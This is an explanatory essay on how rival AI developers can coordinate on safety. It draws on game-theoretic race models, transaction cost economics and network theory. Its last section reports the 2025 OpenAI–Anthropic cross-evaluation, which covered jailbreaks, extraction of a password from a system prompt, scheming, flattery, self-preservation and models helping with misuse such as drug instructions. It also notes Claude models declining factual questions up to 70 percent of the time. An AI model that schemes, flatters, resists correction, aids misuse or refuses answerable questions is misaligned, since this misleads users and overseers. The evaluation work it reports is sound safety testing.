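# Markets, hierarchies or networks: how competing AI developers can coordinate on safety

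## What must rival AI developers coordinate, and what structures could they use?

Safety coordination among AI developers means that rival companies adopt the same or compatible precautions while still competing for customers, staff and technical leads. The companies that matter most are the frontier developers, which build AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. *AI Safety and Competition*, a study by the economists Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, lists Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon among the large technology companies competing in AI, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the startups. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude and Google makes Gemini. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba build rival models.

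A shared safety practice is a measure that several AI developers follow, such as a test, a reporting rule or a limit on development. They can establish one by signing contracts, relying on personal ties, founding a joint organisation or submitting to a state's rules. Social scientists call each of these arrangements a governance structure, the means by which parties make, adjust and enforce their dealings with one another. The best structure probably depends on the practice, since warning a rival about an attack costs a company far less than postponing a product.

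### Why one company's failure harms the others

A model that fails, or that a criminal misuses, may directly harm people who never bought it, including the customers and staff of other developers. In the extreme case, a catastrophe would harm every firm, including those that had no part in the project that caused it.

A scandal at one developer also lowers confidence in all the others, because most of the public cannot tell developers' precautions apart. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, cites the nuclear industry as an example. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, American nuclear operators created and funded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a private regulator that evaluates plants and shares the results within the industry. Even companies that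 had run their own reactors without incident had reason to pay for it.

Legislators may also respond to an accident with rules for the whole industry. If they write those rules in a hurry, the rules burden careful developers as well as careless ones. The problem is haste rather than strictness. Askell, Brundage and Clark observe that airlines profit from strict government attention to safety and from detailed investigation of every incident.

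### Five tasks

Developers who say they want to "coordinate on safety" may mean any of five things, and the sacrifice differs from one to the next.

Sharing threat and vulnerability information means telling rivals about an attack, a way around a model's safeguards, or a flaw that their models may have too. A company that sends a frank report risks embarrassing itself or revealing how its systems work, while the recipients get most of the benefit. Each company therefore has some reason to read everyone else's reports and file few of its own.

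To agree on common tests, companies must choose the same measurements of dangerous capabilities and safeguards, so that their results can be compared. They all gain from having a single test, but each would prefer the one its own staff built or the one on which its models do well. Some technical standards are self-enforcing once they exist. In the OpenAI paper's example, a manufacturer that departs from the USB standard ends up with a connector that fits almost nothing. Safety tests lack this property, because an untested model works just as well for the customer.

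Verifying compliance means having someone other than the developer check whether it carried out a promised practice. The checker may need to see what companies guard most closely, such as unreleased models, training records and security arrangements. Expertise matters as much as access. In one of OpenAI's hypothetical cases, a company sells drone software with a failure rate that satisfies the regulator, but the software's built-in explanations of its behaviour are misleading and serve mainly to reassure. The regulator lacks the knowledge to notice, and other companies adopt the same practice until a catastrophe exposes it.

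Developers have only hours or days to respond jointly to an incident. When an attacker uses several companies' models at once, the companies may have to warn one another, block the same accounts, preserve evidence and withdraw a feature. They cannot negotiate who does what during the attack, so they have to agree on roles and contacts beforehand.

Limiting the pace of development or release is the most demanding kind of coordination for companies. They would agree to delay a training run or a launch, or to stay below some level of capability until safeguards catch up, even though each is trying to get ahead of the others. Such a pact also resembles the agreements to restrain competition that antitrust law forbids.

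### A two-firm example

Some of these tasks need little more than mutual trust, while others need someone with the power to punish. An example from game theory, the mathematics of interdependent choices, shows the difference. Two developers each decide whether to be careful or to rush. The numbers show one developer's net payoff, and the other's situation is identical.

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
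|---|---|---|
| This firm is careful | 3 | 1 |
| This firm rushes | 4 | 2 |

The two firms face a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival is careful, a firm gets 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful. If its rival rushes, it gets 2 by rushing and 1 by being careful. Each firm does better by rushing whatever the other does, so both rush and get 2, although each would get 3 if both were careful.

Enforcement helps here where trust does not, because even a firm that is certain of its rival's good faith gains 1 by rushing. Suppose an authority imposes a penalty greater than 1 on any firm that rushes. The payoff from rushing then falls from 4 to below 3 if the rival takes care, and from 2 to below 1 if the rival rushes, so care is the better choice either way. The penalty must be larger when verification is weaker. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, it must exceed 2 to have the same effect.

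If the 4 is lowered to 2.5 and the other numbers stay the same, a firm with a careful rival gets 3 from care and only 2.5 from rushing, so neither firm wants to break away once both are careful. If its rival rushes, a firm still does better by rushing too, getting 2 instead of 1. The game now has two stable outcomes, mutual care and mutual rushing, and game theorists call it an assurance game or stag hunt. Both firms will be careful without a penalty if each has good reason to believe the other will be.

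The payoffs also determine how confident a firm must be that its rival will be careful before care is the better bet. Let *p* be the firm's estimate of that probability. The expected payoff is 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) for care and 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) for rushing, so care is better when *p* is above two-thirds. A firm that puts the chance at 60 percent will rush, even though it would prefer mutual care and its rival may feel the same.

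The OpenAI paper lists five conditions that favour cooperation, each matching a part of this example. High trust is a high *p*. A "shared upside" is a larger reward for mutual care (the 3), and low "advantage" is a smaller gain from rushing alone (the 2.5). Low "exposure" is a milder loss for a firm that is careful while its rival rushes (the 1), and a "shared downside" is a worse result when both rush (the 2). Moving any one of these four payoffs by half a point in the helpful direction lowers the necessary confidence from two-thirds to one-half. A rule that every product must meet a safety standard to enter the market reduces exposure. OpenAI's example is the European Union's restriction on lead solder. A manufacturer that complied lost little if a rival did not, because the rival could not sell there.

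### Which game the developers are playing

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a shared danger is not enough to make everyone careful in the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or beyond human level. Because a catastrophe would strike every competitor, the loss appears in all of their payoffs and cancels out when each competitor compares its options. Each is then driven by the fear that someone else will reach AGI first.

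The argument depends on whether developers think their own restraint affects the chance of disaster. In the two-firm example, suppose a disaster would reduce each firm's payoff by 10, whoever caused it. If a firm believes the disaster is equally likely whatever it does, its expected payoffs from rushing and from being careful fall by the same amount, and rushing stays ahead by 1. But if it believes that rushing while its rival is careful would add 15 percentage points to the chance of disaster, rushing alone carries an extra expected loss of 1.5. Its payoff then falls from 4 to 2.5, below the 3 it would get if both firms were careful, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. A firm that says "if we stop, someone worse will do it" is assuming that its own restraint makes no difference.

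Other writers reject the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the payoff matrix that supporters of racing seem to have in mind, in which racing is the best choice for both sides. It disputes this matrix on the grounds that racing sacrifices safety, that the prize may be smaller than supporters suppose, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. A philosophy teacher's essay is titled *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*. *Against racing to AGI* also warns that the numbers in such matrices are only rankings. Rankings are enough to establish whether rushing is always the better choice, but the two-thirds threshold depends on the sizes of the gains and losses, for which there is no agreed measure.

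### The University of Chicago model

In reality, more than two developers are competing, and each repeatedly divides money, computing power and staff between going faster and being safer. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this choice. Each firm in the model has limited resources. Devoting more to speed raises its chance of reaching AGI first but leaves less for safety. Devoting more to safety lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe from unsafe AGI, but delays AGI's arrival.

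The first result is that splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms leads each firm to put a larger share of its resources into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

There is also a critical number of firms above which the expected value of achieving AGI is negative, yet firms race anyway. With fewer firms, each can expect to gain from achieving AGI, even allowing for the risk. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had competed, so it may as well compete and hope to win (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026). This is the cancelling argument again, now as a result of a model with many firms.

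Whether limits on resources help depends on the same critical number of firms. More resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner. Above the critical number, they also make catastrophe more likely, so a limit on computing power, for example, would reduce the danger. Below it, the effect on danger reverses, because developers with more resources can work on safety alongside capabilities, and a limit makes that harder. A government that restricted computing power in an industry with few firms could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous when it arrives. To avoid this, the government would need to know whether its industry is above or below the critical number, which presumably depends on things that are hard to observe, such as how likely the firms think catastrophe is and how much they value winning.

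Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company can credibly commit to a slower and safer course, its competitors slow down too, and all may end up better off. In the simple two-firm prisoner's dilemma, a rival would exploit such a commitment. Companies in their model also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, because a rule that binds everyone relieves each of them of the pressure to keep up. Mergers, or a cautious public project that enters the race, can also improve matters in some conditions.

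These results are theoretical, and other models give different ones. In Polborn's (2025) model of a contest, each player chooses how recklessly to act. The danger arises as soon as there are two competitors, the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can last, and additional players make the contest less reckless. Choi and colleagues find that competition can make firms deploy too early or too late. Firms release too early when the first to market has a large advantage, and this is more likely when their technologies are similar. But a firm may also wait while its rivals experiment, and learn from their accidents. The result that more competition reduces safety therefore depends on a fixed pool of resources and a large reward for being first. Those conditions fit the race to AGI better than they fit the sale of an ordinary AI product.

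### Market, hierarchy and network

The sociologist Walter Powell's *Neither Market nor Hierarchy* (1990) is the standard account of where penalties, credible commitments and grounds for trust can come from. It compares three ways of organising economic life, and the table summarises the main points.

| | Market | Hierarchy | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the tie | Contract and property rights | Employment | Complementary strengths |
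| Means of resolving conflict | Haggling, then the courts | Orders and supervision | Reciprocity and reputation |
| Flexibility | High | Low | Medium |
| Commitment between the parties | Low | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Climate | Precision or suspicion | Formal, bureaucratic | Open-ended, mutual benefit |

In a market, independent parties agree on a specific exchange at a price. They don't need to trust each other, because the law can enforce the agreement, and they owe each other nothing once the exchange is complete. In a hierarchy, a superior assigns work and settles disputes. Powell considers hierarchies reliable, because they can repeat a task to a set quality, and accountable, because they can document how they used their resources, but slow to cope with sudden change.

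A network depends on continuing relationships between parties that need resources others control. Powell, quoted in Ronfeldt's *Organizational forms compared* (2016), says these parties agree to "forego the right to pursue their own interests at the expense of others". Ronfeldt remarks that people in other kinds of organisation behave this way too, and that every form needs some trust. Powell considers networks especially good at passing on things that are hard to price, such as know-how, because people most readily believe information from someone they have dealt with before. He also warns that networks shut out newcomers through unwritten rules, and that every point of contact can become a point of conflict.

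Reciprocity can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided that the game continues. Suppose that the two firms face the same choice repeatedly, and that each responds to a single rush by always rushing afterwards. A firm that rushes gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round. Care is then worthwhile as long as each round counts for at least half as much as the one before. The weekly exchange of threat reports between companies fits this pattern fairly well. A race whose winner might take everything does not, because there may be no later round in which to retaliate.

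Contracts between developers, or between a developer and an outside tester, are market arrangements. Informal ties are network arrangements, such as those between researchers who once worked together, security staff who know whom to call, and scientists who meet at the same conferences. State rules are the closest thing to hierarchy that independent companies face. The fit is imperfect because Powell meant a firm and its employees, and a regulator does not employ the developers. But a regulator can still give orders, inspect and punish without the developers' consent, which is what matters in the prisoner's dilemma. A merger would be hierarchy in Powell's original sense, since it would put former rivals under one management.

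A consortium is a formal organisation that competing firms fund and govern for a shared purpose. Its members keep their own owners, products and secrets, as in a market, but accept a common budget, a board and some rules, as in a hierarchy. Economists call a structure between the two a hybrid. The Frontier Model Forum, through which leading developers have exchanged safety information since 2023, is a consortium. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning in September 2026, would also regulate its own members.

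Many writers would put networks in the same middle position. *Understanding integrated care*, an article on health services, describes them as a golden mean that combines the flexibility of markets with the commitment of hierarchies. Powell once called networks "hybrid" himself, but by 1990 he had dropped the word because he thought a scale from market to hierarchy was historically inaccurate and obscured forms of cooperation with a logic of their own. His objection matters in practice for AI developers. A consortium can fine or expel a member that breaks its rules, if the members have given it that power, whereas an informal circle of researchers can only cut off contact. But two engineers who trust each other can pass on a warning in minutes, before any committee has met.

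## What does transaction cost theory predict for shared safety work?

Transaction cost economics explains why people run some dealings through markets, others inside a single organisation, and others through arrangements in between. Transaction costs are the costs of finding, negotiating with and monitoring a partner, and of adapting and enforcing the deal, as distinct from the cost of the work itself. Two AI developers that agree to test each other's models need computers and engineers whatever form their agreement takes. Their transaction costs come from paying lawyers and inspectors, arguing over what counts as a dangerous result, and waiting for everyone to agree to change an outdated test. These costs vary a good deal with the form of the agreement. The theory predicts that parties will tend to choose the structure that keeps them lowest, and that they will do better when they choose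 it.

### From Coase to Williamson

Economists in the 1930s taught that prices direct resources to their best use. Inside a company, though, a worker moves from one department to another because a manager says so. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why firms exist if markets work so well. He argued that using a market has costs, because buyers have to discover the relevant prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange.

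A long contract avoids some of that negotiation, but the buyer cannot know years ahead exactly what it will want, so the contract describes the service in general terms and leaves the details until later. An employment contract leaves the most detail open. The employee agrees, for a wage, to follow the employer's directions within certain limits, and the contract need state only those limits. Coase added that a firm must coordinate more cheaply than the market would, because its owner can always go back to buying from outsiders.

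Oliver Williamson, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, turned this idea into a testable theory. In his prize lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), he recalls that the concept had earned a bad name because an economist could always find some transaction cost to explain any outcome after the fact. He therefore insisted that a cost matters to the choice of structure only if it differs between structures. By this rule, a slow committee counts against an AI safety consortium only if a set of contracts, or a regulator, would have been faster.

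### What makes a contract costly

One of Williamson's two assumptions about people is bounded rationality, which means that they try to act rationally but have limited knowledge and foresight. Every complex contract is therefore incomplete. For example, two developers that promise to report "serious incidents" to each other cannot list every incident a future model might cause.

The other assumption is opportunism, which *Strategizing, Economizing, and Economic Organization* (Williamson, 1991) defines as "self-interest seeking with guile". An opportunist misleads a partner or exploits a gap in the agreement. The assumption does not require everyone to be an opportunist. *Organizing Around Transaction Costs* (Crook, Combs and colleagues, 2013) explains that managers cannot tell beforehand which partners will take advantage of them, so they spend money on screening and safeguards for all.

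Limited foresight and opportunism cause contracting problems only when they occur together. People who could foresee everything could write a complete contract, with no gaps to exploit. If nobody were opportunistic, the parties could cover any gaps with a single clause promising to adjust fairly when circumstances change.

The risks of a transaction depend on its features. The most important one in Williamson's theory is asset specificity, which is how much value an investment loses if the relationship it was made for ends. For example, a testing company might spend $10 million on a secure laboratory designed around one developer's systems and worth only $2 million to anyone else. Before building it, the company can refuse any price below $10 million. Afterwards, it is better off accepting $3 million than walking away, and the developer knows this. If the work changes in some unforeseen way,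 the developer can use that as an excuse to reopen the price, which economists call hold-up. A testing company that foresees this will not build the laboratory without some protection, such as payment in advance or a share in the developer's business.

Crook and colleagues distinguish volume uncertainty, which is about demand, from technological uncertainty, which is about how technology will change. Both make it hard to write a contract that covers what will happen. A third kind, behavioural uncertainty, arises when one party cannot judge what the other is doing because the work is too complex or out of sight. The other party can then cut corners unnoticed.

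Frequency is how often the parties repeat a transaction. A one-off exchange needs only a simple contract. When exchanges recur for years, the parties must anticipate more future conditions and have more chances to quarrel, but they can spread the cost of a permanent office or dispute procedure over many exchanges.

### Three cost curves

Williamson's *Comparative Economic Organization* (1991) combines these ideas in one model that compares the market, the hybrid and the hierarchy. In this model, each form has its own kind of contract law and its own way of adapting to change.

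The difference in contract law affects how the parties settle disputes. In a market, they go to court. Parties to a hybrid expect to keep dealing with each other, so they write looser contracts and usually take disputes to an arbitrator. In a hierarchy, a manager decides, and courts will rarely hear a dispute between two departments of the same company.

These structures are good at different kinds of adaptation. When chips become scarce, their price rises and every buyer economises without consulting the others. Williamson calls this autonomous adaptation, and markets do it best. But sometimes the parties' responses will conflict unless they change together, and a price alone can't coordinate them. This coordinated adaptation is easier when the parties answer to a common superior.

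Let *k* stand for asset specificity, and let *M*(*k*), *X*(*k*) and *H*(*k*) be the costs of governing the same transaction through a market, a hybrid and a hierarchy. When *k* is zero, the market is the cheapest and the hierarchy the most expensive (*M*(0) < *X*(0) < *H*(0)), because the hierarchy pays for administration and its employees have weaker incentives than an independent supplier that might lose the customer. As *k* rises, the threat to take one's business elsewhere weakens and the need to adapt together grows. All three costs increase, with the market's rising fastest and the hierarchy's slowest.

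To see how the best choice changes with *k*, suppose that *M* = 1 + 4*k*, *X* = 3 + 2*k* and *H* = 7 + *k*.

| Specificity (*k*) | Market | Hybrid | Hierarchy | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | Market |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 8 | Market or hybrid |
| 2 | 9 | 7 | 9 | Hybrid |
| 4 | 17 | 11 | 11 | Hybrid or hierarchy |
| 5 | 21 | 13 | 12 | Hierarchy |

The hybrid costs the same as the market when 3 + 2*k* = 1 + 4*k*, which gives *k* = 1, and the same as the hierarchy when 3 + 2*k* = 7 + *k*, which gives *k* = 4. Between those points the hybrid is cheapest. At *k* = 2 the market and the hierarchy both cost 9, so anyone who compared only those two would be indifferent between them and miss the hybrid, which costs 7. Nobody has measured such curves for AI safety work, and specificity has no natural unit. The model is useful for the order it predicts, with light structures for generic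 investments and heavier ones as the parties become locked in.

### Why frequent change is hard on hybrids

All three structures work less well when conditions change often, but Williamson claims that hybrids are affected most. A company buying in a market can change its plans without asking anyone, and a manager in a hierarchy can issue an order. The members of a hybrid need one another's consent, which takes time, and a member that likes the old terms can withhold consent until it gets something in return.

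In the numerical example, suppose that more frequent disturbances add 1 to the cost of the market and of the hierarchy, but 2 to the cost of the hybrid. The hybrid is then cheapest when *k* is between 1.5 and 3, rather than between 1 and 4. If the disturbances add 3 to the hybrid's cost instead, it is never the only cheapest structure. All three structures cost 10 at *k* = 2, and at every other value of *k* either the market or the hierarchy is cheaper than the hybrid.

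This is awkward for AI developers, since a consortium is a hybrid and the technology changes quickly. If six members must all approve any change to a shared test, and each has a 90 percent chance of agreeing within a month, independently of the rest, the chance that all six agree in time is 0.9⁶, or 53 percent. With twelve members it falls to 28 percent. If any four of the six can approve a change, the chance rises to 98 percent. Majority voting removes most of the delay, but it lets some members bind others, which is a step towards hierarchy, and an outvoted member may leave.

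Management scholar Nicolai Foss (2007) argues in *"Disturbances" in Transaction Cost Economics* that Williamson should have focused on how well the parties can anticipate disturbances rather than how often they occur, since frequency should not matter if the parties can see them coming. Developers know, for example, that more capable models are on the way, so they can agree now to repeat a test whenever a new model uses some multiple of the computing power of the last. But they cannot write a rule in advance for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, so they need to agree on who will decide in such cases.

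There is little evidence on this point. In 2007, Foss knew of virtually no empirical work on it apart from a new study by Yadong Luo of 188 foreign joint ventures in an emerging economy. Luo found more opportunism where partners could not verify information and where they thought the law could not be enforced. Luo had also expected more opportunism in unstable industries, but no such effect appears in the summary of results that Foss reproduces. Crook and colleagues later pooled three studies of the choice between markets and hybrids and found that unpredictable demand was associated with more use of hybrids. One explanation is that a hybrid lets a company keep its options open without building something it may not need. Williamson's argument is therefore a good reason to give a consortium a fast way to amend its rules, but it does little to justify giving up on consortia.

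### The five safety tasks

Applying the theory to AI developers requires treating their coordination problem as a transaction. Williamson began with a buyer and a supplier, one of which might acquire the other. AI developers, by contrast, are rivals that exchange information, access or restraint.

Sharing threat information requires few investments specific to the arrangement. A secure channel and a common reporting format cost little, and security staff are valuable to any employer. However, a company cannot take back a disclosed secret if the arrangement collapses. Members also cannot easily tell when another member withholds a report. But members exchange information constantly, so a small permanent office can pay for itself. The theory suggests a light structure, perhaps a simple hybrid, for everything except the most sensitive material.

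Most of the investment in common tests keeps its value if the partners stop cooperating. A developer can keep using a good biological-weapons test on its own models, and loses only the software and staff time spent fitting the test to the shared format. Everyone can read the scores, but it is harder to see how a company got them. It may have trained the model on similar questions, or submitted a more cautious version than the one it sells. Choosing and updating the test therefore seems suited to a hybrid, but trusting the results depends on verification.

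Verification rates high on the two variables that matter most in the theory, which are how specific the investments are to one relationship and how hard the work is to observe. An inspector has to learn one developer's systems in detail and build secure tools to examine them, and much of this is useless elsewhere. The developer comes to depend on the inspector too, once it has shown the inspector its secrets and has few other qualified inspectors to turn to. Either side can exploit this dependence. The developer may demand a lenient report, and the inspector may demand a higher fee. It is also hard to tell whether the inspector looked carefully.

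Applied literally, transaction cost theory leads to bad advice on safety verification. When an investment is highly specific and the work is hard to judge, the usual remedy is to bring the work inside the firm. A developer that did so would have an excellent internal safety team, but outsiders would have no independent check. This structure might be cheapest for the developer, but it defeats the purpose of verification, which requires an outside body with secure funding and rights of access that the developer cannot withdraw when it dislikes a report.

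A joint response to an incident requires fairly specific investments in contacts, rehearsals and technical connections between particular companies. The need for coordinated adaptation is extreme because the companies must act together within hours. Incidents serious enough to require this are presumably rare, so a large standing organisation is hard to justify. Coase's employment contract suggests a cheaper solution. Developers could agree in advance that a named coordinator may order them to take certain actions during an emergency, such as blocking an account or preserving records, and write down only the limits of that authority.

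A company that agrees to slow development makes an unusual investment, the lead it gives up. If the pact fails after six months, it cannot recover the lost time. Its computers are less specific to the pact, since it can use them to serve customers in the meantime. Compliance is very hard to observe, because a secret training run may look like ordinary computing from outside and research can continue on a small scale. New competitors and new methods will also keep making the terms outdated. High specificity and hidden conduct both point towards hierarchy, which among independent rivals means a merger or state control. Analysing the pact as a prisoner's dilemma leads to the same conclusion.

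### Costs that fall on outsiders

In Williamson's model, the best structure is the one with the lowest costs for the parties. That standard is reasonable for a car maker and its supplier, because they bear most of the consequences. But a failure of AI safety may mainly harm people who had no part in the arrangement.

*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) illustrates this kind of harm with a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbouring farm. A third steer would destroy another $3 worth of crops each year. If the rancher is liable for damage, keeping that steer costs him $3 in compensation. If he is not liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, which he gives up by keeping it. Either way the steer costs him $3, so he keeps it only if the extra beef is worth more. If bargaining costs nothing, the liability rule affects who pays but not the size of the herd.

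Coase recognized that bargaining has costs. People have to find out whom to deal with, negotiate, draw up terms and inspect the results. When a harm affects many people, as factory smoke does, this may cost more than the bargain is worth. Harm from AI is more like the smoke than the straying cattle. Suppose a precaution would cost a developer $50 million and spare each of 100 million people an expected loss of $2. The precaution is worth $200 million to them, so they would gain by paying the developer to take it. But if negotiating costs each person $5, nobody will take part, and the developer will skip a precaution that would have brought a net gain of $150 million.

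The comparison therefore has to include outsiders' losses. In the earlier example, at *k* = 3, the market costs the parties 13, the hybrid 9 and the hierarchy 10, so the developers choose the hybrid. If the expected harm to outsiders is 8 under the market, 5 under the hybrid and 2 under the hierarchy, the totals are 21, 14 and 12, and the hierarchy is best for society. If developers prefer a consortium to regulation, this may show only that the consortium costs them less.

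Government control has costs of its own, so the comparison so far does not show that the state should take over. Coase called government a "super-firm" that can impose by decree what a company would have to buy. This can save enormous bargaining costs when many people are affected. But government has no competitors to keep it efficient, it responds to political pressure, and its general rules will apply in some cases where they make no sense. In the example, if the regulator's mistakes add another 3 in costs, the hierarchy's total rises to 15 and the hybrid becomes the better choice. Coase also counted doing nothing among the options. He believed that economists overestimated the benefits of regulation, but he admitted that only studying how each arrangement works in practice could settle where the boundary should lie.

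Environmental policy offers a closer parallel than car parts do. Bougherara, Grolleau and Mzoughi (2005), in *Can Williamson's Analysis of Discrete Structural Alternatives Help Regulators Choose Between Environmental Policy Instruments?*, treat the relation between a regulator and a polluter as a transaction. They match pollution prices with markets, voluntary agreements between industry and government with hybrids, and direct orders with hierarchy, though they concede that the fit is rough. They add two variables to Williamson's: how hard it is to measure each company's contribution to the harm, and how much the companies differ. A single technical standard works well if companies run similar plants and their technology is stable. AI developers' technology is not stable, and their operations may not be similar either.

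Bougherara and colleagues also observe that regulators can be opportunistic. A government may encourage companies to invest in expensive equipment and change the rules once the money is spent. An AI developer that built its security and testing around one set of official requirements would face the same risk. Companies that expect this will invest less, so a regulator that wants costly safety measures has to make its promises believable.

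### How well the theory has predicted

Crook and colleagues combined the results of 143 studies, with 101,937 observations in total. They measured how strongly each variable correlates with greater integration, meaning a move from market towards hybrid or hierarchy. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

| Variable | Correlation with greater integration |
|---|---|
| Hard-to-observe conduct | 0.24 |
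| Frequency | 0.14 |
| Asset specificity | 0.12 |
| Unpredictable technology | 0.02 |
| Unpredictable demand | 0.02 |

Three of the five variables work as Williamson said they would. The correlations for technology and demand are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even the largest correlation is modest. Squaring the correlations shows that hard-to-observe conduct accounts for about 6 percent of the variation and asset specificity for between 1 and 2 percent. Crook and colleagues conclude that managers must be weighing other things as well. However, an earlier meta-analysis, *Make, buy, or ally* (Geyskens, Steenkamp and Kumar, 2006), found strong support for the theory both when firms chose between making and buying and when they chose between allying and buying.

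For AI safety, the ranking of the predictors matters more than the sizes of their effects. The strongest predictor is whether one party can see and judge what the other is doing, while rapid technological change has no measurable effect of its own. This suggests that people evaluating a proposed safety agreement should first ask how members would detect a breach, and then how quickly the agreement will go out of date.

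Crook and colleagues also found a stronger tendency to integrate when an asset was rare and hard to copy as well as specific (0.19, against 0.10 for assets that were only specific). A frontier model and its training methods fit that description. Developers will want to keep such assets in-house for competitive reasons, even if they don't fear being cheated. This will make them reluctant to let inspectors in.

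Companies that matched their structure to the transaction as the theory recommends also performed better, with a correlation of 0.13, though only five studies tested this. Crook and colleagues suggest that the effect may look small because badly matched firms tend to fail and drop out of the data. Bad arrangements between AI developers have had little time to fail, so there is little reason to assume that the current ones are well matched. Williamson expected bad matches to be routine, even among established companies.

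All these studies concern ordinary commercial decisions, and "performance" means how well the firm does. They provide no evidence on whether a well-matched structure protects the public.

### Whether safeguards breed bad faith

The assumption of opportunism is the most criticized part of the theory. In *Opportunism and its Critics*, Williamson (1993) acknowledged that economists increasingly accepted bounded rationality, but that his description of self-interest remained controversial.

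Sumantra Ghoshal and Peter Moran made the best-known attack on transaction cost theory in 1996. They argue that by telling managers to guard against opportunism, the theory may produce the behaviour it assumes. Employees under surveillance conclude that their employer distrusts them, so they lose their own commitment to the work and behave well only when someone is watching. The employer sees this, decides that the controls were necessary and adds more.

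In his reply, published the same year, Williamson argued that partners should admit openly that either might be tempted to cheat, because if they avoid the subject out of politeness, they discover the temptation later, when it does more harm. While they are still on good terms, they can guard against opportunism by exchanging credible commitments, for instance by each putting something valuable at stake. He considered this quite different from treating everybody as a suspect.

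Ghoshal and Moran wrote mainly about employees, and their argument applies best to the people who do safety work inside AI companies. An engineer who reports flaws out of conscience may stop looking for them once the job becomes filling in an inspector's checklist. Rival companies have less goodwill for inspection to destroy, and inspection may even create some. In an assurance game, reliable inspection gives each developer the confidence that others will be careful, which it needs in order to be careful itself. This favours checks that developers impose on one another equally and whose results they can all see.

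Other critics think that many conflicts involve no guile. *Let's Give Opportunism the Proper Back Seat* (Lumineau and Verbeke, 2016) discusses a proposal by Nicolai Foss and Libby Weber to trace costly conflicts to bounded rationality alone, since people in different positions frame the same situation differently. Lumineau and Verbeke welcome the attempt, noting that scholars had credibly criticised the opportunism assumption for decades without making much progress on an alternative. For developers, the distinction affects which remedies are useful. If one company fails to report an incident because its staff understood "serious" differently, a fine will mostly teach them to consult a lawyer before they report anything. A shared list of worked examples, and someone to call in doubtful cases, would do more good.

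## Can contracts and market pressure produce shared safety practices?

Two willing companies can make a contract without creating a new organisation, provided there is a court that both accept. Suppose two frontier developers agree in writing to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to hold back any model that scores too high. They have to specify which models count, which test to use, how hard the testers must try to draw out a dangerous answer, what score triggers a delay, and what a company must do to end one. A company in a hurry will look for loopholes in each of these terms, for instance by calling its new model an update of the old one.

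To enforce a safety contract, each company must be able to observe what the other does. Releases are public, but training and testing are not. Even a company that learns of a breach, perhaps from an engineer who has changed jobs, may be unable to prove it in court without exposing its informant or its own secrets.

The harder a violation is to prove, the larger the penalty the contract needs. In the two-firm example, the penalty had to exceed 2 if inspectors caught half of all violations. If a court upholds only 60 percent of the resulting complaints, a violator pays 30 percent of the time, and the penalty must exceed 3.3. But American courts generally award a party only what it lost through the breach, and they refuse to enforce an agreed sum that looks like a punishment. A rival's loss may be small or impossible to calculate, and most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people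 who never signed the contract.

### What the parties cannot write down

Safety contracts have especially wide gaps because nobody knows what the next model will be able to do. A promise to test for biological weapons doesn't cover a model that can break into other companies' computers. The parties can promise to renegotiate when new dangers appear, but by then one of them may be far ahead and have little reason to accept new limits. A vague duty to take "reasonable precautions" can cover new dangers, but a judge with little knowledge of AI then has to decide what was reasonable, perhaps years after the release.

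When a contract doesn't cover a situation, the owner of an asset decides how to use it. Economists call this right residual control. A developer owns its models, computers and records, so every gap in a safety contract gives it more discretion. The parties can hand over some of that control in advance, for example by naming an expert to make binding rulings on whether the agreement covers a new model.

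### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results simultaneously in August. OpenAI (2025) described the exercise as the first of its kind. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, all of which were already available to customers. OpenAI accessed the Claude models through Anthropic's public API, which customers use to connect their software to a model. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

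Some of OpenAI's tests checked whether a model keeps following the instructions of the business that deploys it when a user tries to override them. In one, testers tried to trick the model into revealing a password they had given it, and Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly. The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's trained safeguards. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest scheming rates.

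Anthropic looked for flattery of users, self-preservation, help with misuse and abilities that could undermine safety testing, among other things, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Anthropic's summary of its results, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, reports that no model was egregiously misaligned and that OpenAI's o3 behaved better than Anthropic's Opus 4 on most measures. The other three OpenAI models cooperated with misuse more readily, and Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) says this included detailed instructions for making drugs. Each company published some results that favoured its rival, which is a modest reason to trust the results.

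The scores are not a sound basis for ranking the models. In one test, OpenAI's staff replayed prompts that people had devised to attack OpenAI's models. Claude resisted them well, but it may have other weaknesses that nobody had looked for. In one jailbreak test, the Claude models matched o3 once OpenAI accounted for mistakes by its automatic grader. OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the results appeared, so these covered models that it was already replacing.

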